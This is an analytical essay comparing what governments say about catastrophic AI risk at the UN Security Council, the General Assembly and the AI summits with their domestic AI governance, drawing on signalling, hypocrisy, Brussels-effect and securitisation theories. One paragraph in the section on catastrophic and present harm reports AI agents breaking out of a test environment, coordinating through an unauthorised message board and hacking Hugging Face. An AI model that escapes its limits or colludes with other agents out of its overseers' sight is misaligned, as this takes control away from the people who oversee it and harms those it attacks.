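# How governments speak abroad about catastrophic AI risk, and how that compares with their record of governing AI at home

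## The forums, the risks and the question

On 23 September 2026, the United Nations Security Council met to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI models, told members that such systems could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) that France asked for an international framework of rules, Britain argued that governments could not leave public protection to companies, and China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, while the United States opposed any global regulator.

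Each of these governments also has a record of governing AI at home. AI already helps decide who receives welfare payments, whom the police stop and what children see on their phones, and national responses range from enforced laws to almost nothing. A government can warn the world about a future disaster while doing little about AI at home, or do a good deal at home and say little abroad. Researchers in international relations have long asked whether governments suffer for such gaps. The question is new for AI, and most of the evidence is indirect.

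### What each forum can decide

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, but members negotiate most resolutions informally beforehand and adopt them without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. On international issues, the Assembly makes recommendations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the UN General Assembly?* Every September it holds its General Debate, where presidents and ministers give speeches in turn and no vote follows. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in 2026 (some non-members also speak), compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speaking there commits a government to little. President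 Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI in his 2026 speech, as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, but the request bound neither Türkiye nor anyone else.

The fifteen-member Security Council has much more power because its decisions bind every UN member. Each decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Key facts about the Security Council*. The presidency rotates monthly, and the country that holds it usually picks the theme of a special meeting. Britain used its turn in July 2023 to hold the Council's first formal meeting on AI, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South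 Korea followed in September 2025 and France a year later. Members have also held informal sessions outside the official agenda, known as Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 on AI's part in hate speech and disinformation.

France's meeting was the first to deal specifically with safety risks from increasingly capable systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the subject belonged before a body concerned with war and peace because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Council could in principle respond to such an argument with a binding decision. In practice its AI meetings have consisted of speeches, and a binding decision is hard to imagine while the United States, which holds a veto, rejects global governance of the technology.

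The AI summits are held outside the UN. Britain invited governments and companies to the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other hosts have since held summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no charter or voting rules. The host drafts a declaration and governments choose whether to sign it, but signing creates no legal duty. The summits have still led to some lasting institutions. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces a network of government "safety institutes", which study and test advanced models, back to the Bletchley meeting.

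In 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. It gathers evidence and makes no rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting open to every member state. It was launched in New York in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to the United Nations' transcript *Setting the Scene*, nearly 4,000 people registered an interest in or attended its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, and Estonia's ambassador, one of two co-chairs, said there that the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them.

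The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. Governments discuss military AI mainly in two other forums. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have spent years in Geneva discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. The other forum is a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which, like the civilian AI summits, produce voluntary statements.

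| Venue | Dates | Host or convener | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Debate, UN General Assembly | Every September | UN, New York | Leaders' speeches; the Assembly separately adopts recommendations |
| Security Council meetings on AI | July 2023, Dec 2024, Sept 2025, Sept 2026 | Britain, United States, South Korea, France | Speeches; binding decisions possible, subject to veto |
| AI summits | Nov 2023, May 2024, Feb 2025, Feb 2026 | Britain; South Korea with Britain; France with India; India | Voluntary declarations |
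| Scientific Panel on AI | First report July 2026 | UN General Assembly | Evidence reports |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Launch Sept 2025; sessions July 2026 and 2027 | UN; New York, Geneva, then New York | Exchange of views |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Expert group since 2017 | Treaty parties, Geneva | Consensus reports; a new treaty possible |
| REAIM summits | Feb 2023, Sept 2024, Feb 2026 | Netherlands, South Korea, Spain | Voluntary statements |

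Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still set the agenda, negotiate and decide in these forums, however many companies and campaigners take part. States mostly agree on soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, though there are exceptions such as the binding convention on AI concluded in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states. A government gives up little by signing a voluntary text, so observers can often infer more from a refusal to sign than from a signature. When the Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus, outsiders cannot see which governments changed their minds and which merely kept quiet.

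### Catastrophic risk and present harm

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intent. The standard example is a biological weapon designed with AI's help, and a government that warns of such an attack is asking others to act on a forecast. Kerry and colleagues note that the protein-folding methods that speed up drug discovery could also be used to design such weapons.

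Present harm is damage that AI systems already in use do to people. For example, a welfare office might cut off a family's benefits because of faulty software, or a hiring tool might mark down women. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave the Geneva meeting examples involving children, including chatbots that pose as friends and software that makes sexual images of real children. Because these cases have victims, whom a government can compensate or ignore, its conduct is easier to check than its sincerity about future risks.

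Some dangers now belong under both headings, most plainly cyberattacks. In early 2025 Kerry and colleagues listed AI-aided cyberattacks among the risks already evident, alongside bias and invasions of privacy. By September 2026 France was citing cyber expertise, together with biological and chemical expertise, as a reason for the Security Council to act. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The damage was real but far short of catastrophic. Still, the systems escaped their limits and worked together without permission, which is the mechanism that people who warn about loss of control have in mind.

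Disinformation also belongs to both categories. Kerry and colleagues count false content among the evident risks, and most internet users have seen some. But in the declaration Natorski quotes, the governments at Bletchley named disinformation, along with cybersecurity and biotechnology, as an area where the most capable models might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Readers therefore can't classify a statement by its topic alone and have to look for the scale and date of the harm the speaker has in mind. A minister who says "cyberattack" may mean last month's theft of health records or a possible failure of the national power grid next decade.

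Many governments also raise a third worry, about who owns the technology, which neither term covers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Pakistan supported calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that a slowdown could become a way of keeping poorer countries out. Sorting speeches only into "future catastrophe" and "present harm" would misclassify many from the developing world.

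### Three senses of sequencing

Writers on AI policy often say that a government puts future dangers before present ones, or the reverse. They may mean the order of topics within one text, a change of emphasis over several years, or the order in which the government acts.

The order in which a text raises risks is the easiest thing to observe and probably the easiest to misread. Guterres opened his Geneva speech with machines that make their own choices and lines that nobody can uncross, and only later turned to children and discrimination. But when he came to safety measures, the one pledge he asked companies to make concerned children. A researcher would therefore classify the speech as being about future risks if they recorded its first warning, but about present ones if they recorded its first specific pledge.

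A forum's emphasis can shift over the years without any government changing its mind, because the host chooses the theme. The summits began at Bletchley as the "AI Safety Summit", then became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The Security Council moved in the opposite direction. Many speakers at South Korea's 2025 debate pressed for controls on military AI, and a year later France put loss of control on the agenda. A fair test of whether a government has changed its position is to compare its own statements over time. The United States used the Council's 2023 meeting to warn against using AI for censorship and repression, according to The Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In 2026 its main concern was to prevent a global regulator.

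A government's priorities in practice show in its laws, budgets and enforcement. China's rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content all apply to systems that people already use. In his speech to the UN Security Council, published as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), the domestic achievement Britain's Foreign Secretary chose to mention was the AI Security Institute, which has expertise in testing advanced models. Britain also has laws that cover AI already in use, so his choice shows what the government wanted foreigners to notice rather than all of its priorities at home.

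Much of the argument about sequencing depends on the displacement claim, which holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and action away from present harms. Researchers can detect a shift in attention by counting topics in speeches, but to show a shift in action they need other evidence, such as a regulator dropping a case or a parliament shelving a bill.

### Record, capacity, credibility and influence

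A governance record is what a government has done about AI in use: the laws it has passed, the rules it has enforced, the failures it has admitted and the victims it has compensated. Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, money and legal powers a government has, whether or not it uses them.

The United States has a great deal of capacity but little national law written for AI. President Trump holds that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, though he told the General Assembly that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, as Arab News reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council about steps already taken at home, which MeriTalk summarises in *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*: work with leading companies on testing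 new models, clearinghouses to coordinate repairs of software vulnerabilities, and guidance on how existing law applies. These steps are part of a record, but they mostly build capacity or explain powers the state already had. A small country that copies a foreign AI statute and appoints nobody to enforce it would rank above the United States in an index that counted statutes, but far below it in one that counted experts.

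Credibility is how far other governments or foreign publics believe that a government means what it says and will act on it. Influence is a government's effect on what others agree to, sign or adopt. The American veto gives the United States influence that doesn't depend on credibility, since it would stop a draft resolution on AI whether or not other members trusted Washington's promise to be careful. Kerry and colleagues similarly see no prospect of a broad consensus on limits to military AI unless the United States and China agree first. A government can also be credible but have little influence. In the Council's 2025 debate, Pakistan's defence minister cited the use of autonomous weapons in his country's conflict with India that May. His listeners could have believed him without the Council coming any closer to restricting such weapons.

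### The two questions

The evidence must show whether a government's words abroad match its record at home, and whether a match or mismatch matters to anyone abroad.

A government's words abroad can match its conduct at home even if it governs AI badly. The Trump administration rejects global regulation and wants no new AI-specific rules at home, so its words closely match its conduct. China calls abroad for stronger regulation and regulates AI at home, which also looks consistent. But an outsider can learn little from labels on AI-generated images about whether Beijing is preparing for a loss of control. A useful comparison looks at a government's warnings about the most advanced systems alongside its actions on those systems, and its statements about present harm alongside what it has done for the people harmed.

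It is harder to establish whether the match matters abroad, because foreign governments respond not only to another state's record but also to market access, aid, alliances and the supply of chips and models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself in July because it came with fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. China's record of governing AI had no visible part in that choice. To show that a record matters, researchers would need to find foreign officials or publics who knew about it and believed, signed or adopted something because of it.

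## Theories of whether a record at home matters abroad

A diplomat who hears another government warn of an AI catastrophe can see how that government has behaved at home, but not whether its leaders believe the warning or would accept limits on their own companies. Scholars disagree about how much the record at home matters. Some argue that it should change what foreigners believe or copy. Others argue that governments routinely overlook each other's inconsistencies, or that rules and authority spread without anyone being persuaded.

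### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines "cheap talk", a term from economics, as claims that a listener cannot verify and that a speaker can falsify without direct penalty. A speech in the UN General Debate comes close to this. Sobel and Crawford (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not, such as how serious a danger is, chooses a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

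An example with invented numbers shows why the report is rough. Suppose that a danger's seriousness is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the listener wants to match its effort to the seriousness. The speaker always wants 0.1 more effort than that. It cannot credibly report "0.5", because it would have reason to say the same when the truth was 0.4. At best, the speaker can choose between two messages. "Mild" covers everything below 0.3, and the listener responds with 0.15, the middle of that range. "Serious" covers everything above 0.3, and the listener responds with 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so speakers on either side of 0.3 gain nothing by lying. If the speaker wanted 0.25 more effort than the listener, no message would carry any information.

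How much cheap talk conveys depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. They can share everything if their interests are identical and can communicate nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) applies this work to relations between states and points to a more hopeful result, that a listener can in some cases recover the whole truth when several senders speak about several issues at once.

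Governments' interests in AI partly overlap. No government wants an engineered pandemic, so a warning about one may be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. But a country that leads in AI might also exaggerate a danger to slow its rivals, and Pakistan has already voiced suspicion that a slowdown could shut poorer countries out. Cheap talk is even weaker evidence of the speaker's own intentions, because a government that would refuse binding rules on frontier AI can give the same speech as one that would accept them.

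A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying in advance, for instance to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that voters or other domestic groups will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either. Fearon was writing about crises and grand strategy. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) applies the same distinction to institutions, which can also bind a state or reveal its intentions.

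Domestic AI law can both sink costs and tie a government's hands. Hiring inspectors sinks a cost, while letting citizens sue over wrongful automated decisions ties the government's hands, because courts can hold it to the rule long after the speech. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which a government goes on paying after it has sent the signal, such as a regulator's yearly budget, and reducible costs, part of which it can later recover. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could raise credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs also did so when the costs were low. AI regulation is cheap compared with an army, so a modest law may persuade fewer foreigners than its sponsors hope.

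Governments normally send some messages that carry a penalty for misreporting and others that don't. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a speaker who sends both. As the penalty shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, in which misreporting carries no penalty. By analogy, a statute that nobody enforces should add little to the credibility of a speech.

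Even a law that requires a large sacrifice is evidence that a government means what it says only if the sacrifice would be larger for a government that does not. A country with no frontier AI company gives up almost nothing by banning dangerous models, so its ban is little evidence of how it would behave if it had such a company. The same ban in the United States or China would provoke a fight with powerful firms and perhaps with the armed forces. Most governments also regulate AI for their own voters, without considering foreign diplomats. Foreigners can still learn from these laws, perhaps more than from a gesture made for show, but only about matters where the domestic and international commitments overlap.

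### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong a speech and a law might each be as evidence about a government. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a listener initially gives a government a 40% chance of being "committed", meaning that it would accept binding international rules on frontier AI. The listener thinks that 80% of committed governments and 60% of uncommitted ones would give a speech warning of catastrophe, and that 50% of committed governments and 10% of uncommitted ones have an enforced domestic AI law.

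| What the listener knows | Committed | Uncommitted | Chance that the government is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400 | 600 | 0.40 |
| It gave a warning speech | 320 | 360 | 0.47 |
| It gave the speech and has an enforced law | 160 | 36 | 0.82 |
| It gave the speech and has no enforced law | 160 | 324 | 0.33 |

The speech rules out 80 committed governments and 240 uncommitted ones. Of the 680 that remain, 320 are committed, so the probability that the speaker is committed is 0.47. Half of the 320 have an enforced law, as do 36 of the 360 uncommitted governments. If the listener finds such a law, the probability rises to 160 out of 196, or 0.82. If the listener looks for one and finds none, it falls to 160 out of 484, or 0.33, which is lower than before the speech. A government without an enforced law would then have done better to keep quiet, provided that its silence had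 kept the listener from checking.

The listener starts with odds of 400 to 600, or 0.67, that the government is committed. The speech multiplies these odds by 80/60, or 1.33, and the law multiplies them by 50/10, or 5, so the law affects the result much more. If 40% of uncommitted governments also had enforced AI laws, finding one would raise the probability of commitment from 0.47 to only 0.53, and finding none would lower it to 0.43. Most of the argument about records at home is in effect about whether the true figure for uncommitted governments is closer to 10% or to 40%.

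Two other assumptions matter less but could mislead a listener. The first is the starting figure, which reflects everything already known about the government. A listener who began at 0.05 because of the government's bad reputation would reach only 0.26 after both the speech and the law. The second is that, among uncommitted governments, those that give speeches are no more likely than the rest to have laws. This may be false, because a government keen on its image might make the speech and pass a showpiece law for the same reason. A listener who treated them as independent evidence would then be too trusting.

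### Leadership by example

Scholars of climate diplomacy describe another way that conduct at home can bring influence abroad. A government that cuts its own emissions before asking others to do so shows that cuts are affordable, and other countries can no longer use its inaction as an excuse. It may also make the policy cheaper for those who follow. Germany's solar subsidies in the 2000s, for example, enlarged the market and helped lower the price of panels for everyone. Countries that follow for these reasons do not need to know whether the leader is sincere, because they are copying a policy that works.

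Other countries can also ignore a government's example. The European Union went to the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit with binding emissions targets already in its own law, but the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the final accord without the EU.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that a well-designed British law could become the model for other countries, because few had regulated frontier AI. They listed modelling best practice among the ways domestic law shapes activity abroad. Their paper summarises an expert gathering about a bill that the government was still drafting, so it contains a forecast but no evidence that other countries followed.

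The climate comparison is weakest on catastrophic risk. Governments can measure carbon emissions, but it is hard to tell whether a rule on frontier models has prevented a disaster. Rules on present harm show results sooner. For example, outsiders can see whether wrongful benefit decisions fell after a country began to audit its software. Leadership by example may therefore work best on AI already in use, where other governments can check whether a policy worked.

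Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes a related opportunity for South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran argues that because nobody can fully explain how the most capable models reach their outputs, authority passes to institutions that certify, audit and require disclosure. A middle-sized state that runs such institutions well can win the trust of rival camps and help broker common rules between them. Tran claims that the three countries' practices fit this pattern, but does not claim to prove that the practices caused their influence.

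### Whether hypocrisy has a price

A hypocrisy cost is the support or compliance a government loses when others see that its conduct contradicts its words. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, explains why even a unipole, a state far more powerful than any rival, might incur one. A unipole still needs legitimacy, which only others can grant. It proclaims principles to win their acceptance but then finds those principles inconvenient. Finnemore argues that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines this legitimacy, while judicious hypocrisy can help the unipole reconcile its ideals with its interests.

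This leaves open why powerful states so often escape any penalty. Farrell (2013), writing with Finnemore in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, gives several reasons why the United States does. Allies benefit from the order it maintains and do not want to drive the country towards naked self-interest. They also fear retaliation, for example in trade, so they complain in private. Rivals complain in public, but few can claim to behave better.

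According to the same essay, documentary proof changes these calculations. Before 2013, American officials were preparing a public campaign against Chinese hacking. Chinese officials knew that the United States was hacking them too, but mostly avoided making an issue of it. Then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence analyst, leaked official files that confirmed the American operations. China could no longer stay silent without looking weak, and the United States dropped its campaign. But in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and in 2015 the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets online. Exposure seems to have delayed the American policy without ending it, so the case supports the idea that hypocrisy hurts a government abroad, but less than the essay implied in 2013.

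Resentment of double standards is easy to find. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, discusses why some countries stayed neutral after Russia invaded Ukraine, and quotes an Indonesian commentator who said that the West treats his country as a pawn. Such complaints show that foreigners notice double standards, but they do not show that Indonesia would have sided with the West if the West had behaved better. Indonesia had its own economic and strategic reasons for neutrality.

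An article in War on the Rocks (2024) questions whether governments should judge each other by their consistency. People who condemn inconsistency rely on what Hedley Bull called the domestic analogy, which treats states like citizens who are equal before the law. But the United States and Belgium have very different interests and obligations, and favouring a friend is normal in an alliance, though it would be corrupt in a courtroom. If officials reason this way, they may notice a gap between an ally's speeches on AI and its conduct without holding it against the ally.

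A charge of hypocrisy also needs a principle that the accused government has endorsed. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* points out that the accuser implicitly accepts the principle too, which makes the charge better suited to reforming an existing order than to replacing it. The United States now rejects both global regulation of AI and new AI-specific rules at home, so critics will struggle to call its position hypocritical, though they can still call it reckless. Farrell and Finnemore's essay argued that such candour also does harm, because a leading power that drops the language of common interest signals that it no longer supports the order it leads, and others may then look after themselves. In *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, they go further and say that a world in which words and deeds always match would be unworkable.

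Krasner expects gaps between what states say and what they do to be common and lasting. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) defines organised hypocrisy as a condition in which norms are "decoupled from actions". His main example is sovereignty. States have affirmed for centuries that outsiders should not interfere in their domestic affairs, but rulers have broken this rule whenever it suited them. In *Sovereignty*, Krasner attributes this to rulers caring more about staying in power than about abstract principle.

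Leaders who answer to several audiences have particular reason to say one thing abroad and do another at home. A prime minister may need to satisfy foreign diplomats who want strict limits on AI and domestic companies that want none, and the easiest solution is to give the diplomats a speech and the companies light regulation. Norms at home and abroad often differ, and no world authority can force a choice between them. Krasner uses the term "conventions" for agreements, such as human-rights accords, in which a ruler promises to follow certain domestic practices whatever the other signatories do. The AI summit declarations closely fit this description. A government that breaks such a promise gives the others no reason to break theirs, so they have little direct stake in punishing it.

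Krasner's theory implies that a researcher who finds a gap between a government's AI speeches and its record at home should expect to find the same gap ten years later, with the government's partners still working with it. The theory does not imply that norms are empty. Finnemore's argument implies that at least some of those partners would have stopped working with the government by then.

### Influence without persuasion

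A government can also change what happens abroad without persuading anyone. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the European Union exports its standards through its market, without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. A foreign company that wants to sell in Europe must meet European rules. If making separate versions of its product is expensive, it applies the European standard everywhere. Having paid to comply, it may lobby its own government to impose the same standard on competitors at home.

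*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists the conditions under which a jurisdiction's rules change how companies behave abroad. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must target something that can't escape them by moving away, which is true of consumers but much less true of capital. It must also be hard for companies to behave differently in different markets. For example, European rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, because they sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost none there.

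The EU's AI law is the obvious candidate to repeat this effect, though how far it spreads may depend on the last condition. A developer can switch off a chatbot feature for European users or delay a release there, which keeps the standard local. A safety test before a model is finished is harder to confine to one region, because every customer receives a version of the same model. Caputo and colleagues hoped for a similar "London Effect", but Britain's market is much smaller than Europe's.

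A record at home is important in Bradford's theory because an unenforced rule would not change any company's behaviour. Credibility in the sense of moral standing matters very little. Foreign governments are often unenthusiastic about European rules, and foreign companies would often prefer others, but both go along with them. If a study found a strong link between good AI governance at home and foreign adoption, market size might therefore explain it. Bradford also notes that persuasion, trade conditions and sanctions operate alongside the market.

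According to securitisation theory, the warning itself has power. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When officials name a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver reserves the term for threats that could overturn a state's political order so completely that no other question would matter. Officials who warn that humans might lose control of AI are claiming a threat on this scale, unlike those who warn about biased hiring software.

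Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), expanded the idea into a general framework, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and tries to convince an audience to deal with it outside normal politics. The audience can refuse. Stritzel (2007) identifies the core of the theory as the speech act, the speaker, the audience and conditions that help such a claim succeed, and criticises the theory for internal tensions and vagueness. France's case for the Security Council's fourth meeting on AI, in September 2026, followed this pattern. The other members took part, but the United States rejected a global regulator as the remedy.

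None of this depends much on whether the speaker has governed AI well. A government with a thin record might even gain more authority from a warning, because an emergency is a reason to act without waiting for ordinary rules and regulators. This suggests a possible mechanism for the displacement claim, since agencies that handle discrimination or benefit errors may find it harder to get attention once officials treat AI as a question of survival. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* recommends asking whose security is at stake, from what, and who is to provide it. A poorer country may well answer that the security on offer is for someone else. Western governments often speak of existential risk and Asian ones of national security, and Tran argues that both framings hinder agreement on shared norms.

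### Is one record evidence about the other?

Costly signalling and hypocrisy costs both assume that a foreign official can learn something about how a government would handle frontier AI from how it handles AI already in use. This may be wrong, because the two tasks need different skills. Policing a welfare algorithm takes auditors, discrimination lawyers and an appeals process. Governing a frontier model takes people who can test whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen, access to companies' unreleased systems, and staff with security clearances. A data-protection office with an excellent record may employ nobody who could do any of this work.

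Capacity varies within a single government. Bradford describes the European Union's capacity as extensive in trade and competition and most limited in foreign and security policy, where member states have kept their own powers. Britain shows the opposite pattern in AI. Caputo and colleagues called its AI Safety Institute, as it was then named, the world leader in testing frontier models, but left open which body should hold direct regulatory powers. Britain's expertise in frontier AI was therefore stronger than its legal control, and an observer who judged the country by either one alone would have misjudged the other.

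The political will may not carry over either. A government that fines a recruitment company for a biased tool upsets one firm, but limits on frontier models might mean giving up an economic or military advantage over a rival. A government could be sincere about regulating hiring tools and still be unwilling to consider those limits. If so, many uncommitted governments in the worked example would also have enforced AI laws, and the 10% figure would rise towards 40%.

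Those who think the domestic record matters reply that much of the work of regulation is the same whatever the technology. Bradford defines regulatory capacity as expertise, resources and the authority to impose sanctions, and adds that a government must also have the will to use it. Only the expertise is specific to frontier AI. Whether a company sells benefit-fraud software or develops frontier models, regulators have to inspect it, demand documents it is reluctant to hand over, impose penalties and defend them in court, and ministers have to put up with its complaints. A government that has never done this to a software seller has given no grounds to think it would do it to a leading AI laboratory.

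Tran's work on opaque models strengthens the reply. Regulators approved drugs such as aspirin and modafinil without fully understanding how they work, and relied on trials, reports of side effects, disclosure and compensation. If governments must likewise supervise frontier AI without being able to explain it, experience with such procedures has some value even for officials who at first know little about the models.

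The reply is more convincing about enforcement and political will than about technical skill. A foreign official should therefore learn little from the existence of an AI law, and more from a case in which a government seriously penalized one of its own large companies. The official would learn most from enforcement against a frontier developer, which would test both the government's expertise and its will.

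### Observations that would separate the theories

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. A large, rich jurisdiction that enforces its AI laws might be believed, copied, and obeyed by those who want access to its market. A simple correlation between its record and its influence would not separate these effects, but each theory makes some predictions that the others do not.

| Theory | What researchers should observe if it holds | What would count against it |
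|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Warnings move governments whose interests overlap with the speaker's and leave rivals unmoved | Rivals believe unsupported warnings as readily as partners do |
| Costly signalling | Foreign officials believe a warning more once they learn that the speaker has imposed costs on its own companies | News of costly enforcement leaves their beliefs unchanged |
| Leadership by example | Governments copy policies that worked elsewhere and cite the results, even where they trade little with the leader | Copying follows trade links and ignores results |
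| Hypocrisy costs | Support falls after proof emerges that a government has broken a principle it promoted | Proof brings complaints but no loss of votes, signatures or cooperation |
| Organised hypocrisy | Gaps between speeches and conduct last for years, and partners carry on as before | Governments close the gaps, or lose partners, once others notice |
| Market power | Companies that sell heavily in a market adopt its rules first, whatever they think of its government | Companies with large sales there keep separate, weaker standards elsewhere |
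| Securitisation | Audiences that accept a warning of existential danger grant special powers, whatever the speaker's record | Accepted warnings lead only to ordinary legislation, or only governments with good records gain powers |

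## What governments told foreign audiences, 2023 to 2026

Foreign officials can compare a government's conduct with its warnings only if they know what it warned about. Headlines are a poor guide because a minister may mention the end of humanity in one sentence and spend the next ten on medicine and farming. The details worth looking for in each speech are the danger speakers name first, the harms they leave out, the remedy they propose, and any mention of their own government's record.

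### The General Assembly in 2023

ChatGPT had been public for less than a year when world leaders met at the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that when he mentioned AI to the Assembly in 2017, only two other leaders had done the same.

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, devoted much of his speech to AI. He listed current misuse, such as teenagers breaking into bank accounts and criminals fooling voters with deepfakes. He then turned to frontier systems that might surpass human intelligence and that even their makers cannot explain. He said their main risks were misuse, accident and "misalignment with human objectives". People who fear that AI could cause human extinction usually mean misalignment. Dowden wanted governments to develop safeguards alongside the technology, and offered Britain's coming summit at Bletchley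 as a place to start. His examples of harm involved criminals, terrorists and repressive states, and none involved a democratic government harming its own citizens with bad software, though several had done so by then.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned of threats to democracy, jobs and computer systems, and of wars driven by AI. He described an "even greater threat" that self-taught machines might one day control people. He asked the leading nations to deal with these dangers together and quickly. He mentioned Israel's strength in developing AI but did not describe how Israel governed it.

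Robert Abela, Malta's prime minister, by contrast, complained about headlines that spread fear of machines taking over, and asked leaders not to treat AI as "a coming catastrophe". Yet he too wanted international cooperation, and he was more specific than most about his own country, which was running six pilot projects in areas from health care to traffic. The projects showed that Malta was using AI, but little about how it would protect people if something went wrong.

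Other leaders focused on present harms. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, described a mother who had just gone to the police because boys at her daughter's school had used AI to make pornographic images of the girl. Mia Mottley of Barbados spoke about fake news, and said many countries were not focusing on AI because the climate crisis was taking up all their attention. In her account, a present emergency was drawing attention away from a newer risk, which is the reverse of the displacement claim.

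Dowden and Netanyahu gave the two strongest warnings about advanced AI, but both named present dangers first, so classifying speeches by the first danger they mention would put both under present harm. The speeches also don't show why the two men gave these warnings. Dowden may have been alarmed, but Britain also had a summit to promote, and either could explain what he said.

### Two American speeches in Europe

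Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave the best-known reply to this interest in frontier systems at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. She agreed that huge cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI could threaten humanity's existence. She then asked whether the harm AI was already doing was not also existential for the people it hurt. She gave three examples: an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures, and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.

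Existential risk normally means a threat to humanity as a whole, from which it could never recover, but Harris used "existential" for harm that can ruin one person's life. She did not claim that the harms were equal in scale, and a critic can fairly point out that courts and governments can at least partly put right a wrongful conviction, while extinction would leave nobody to compensate. She wanted governments to deal with the whole range of harms at once, and her examples count against the assumption that only future dangers are serious enough for a summit. They also suggest, though she did not say so, that foreigners have little reason to trust a government with a harder task if it cannot restore one man's health cover.

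Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He presented excessive regulation as the main danger, saying it could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda. He granted that safety concerns did not vanish, but said almost nothing about loss of control or the kinds of victims Harris had described. A year later, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, described Vance's aim as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

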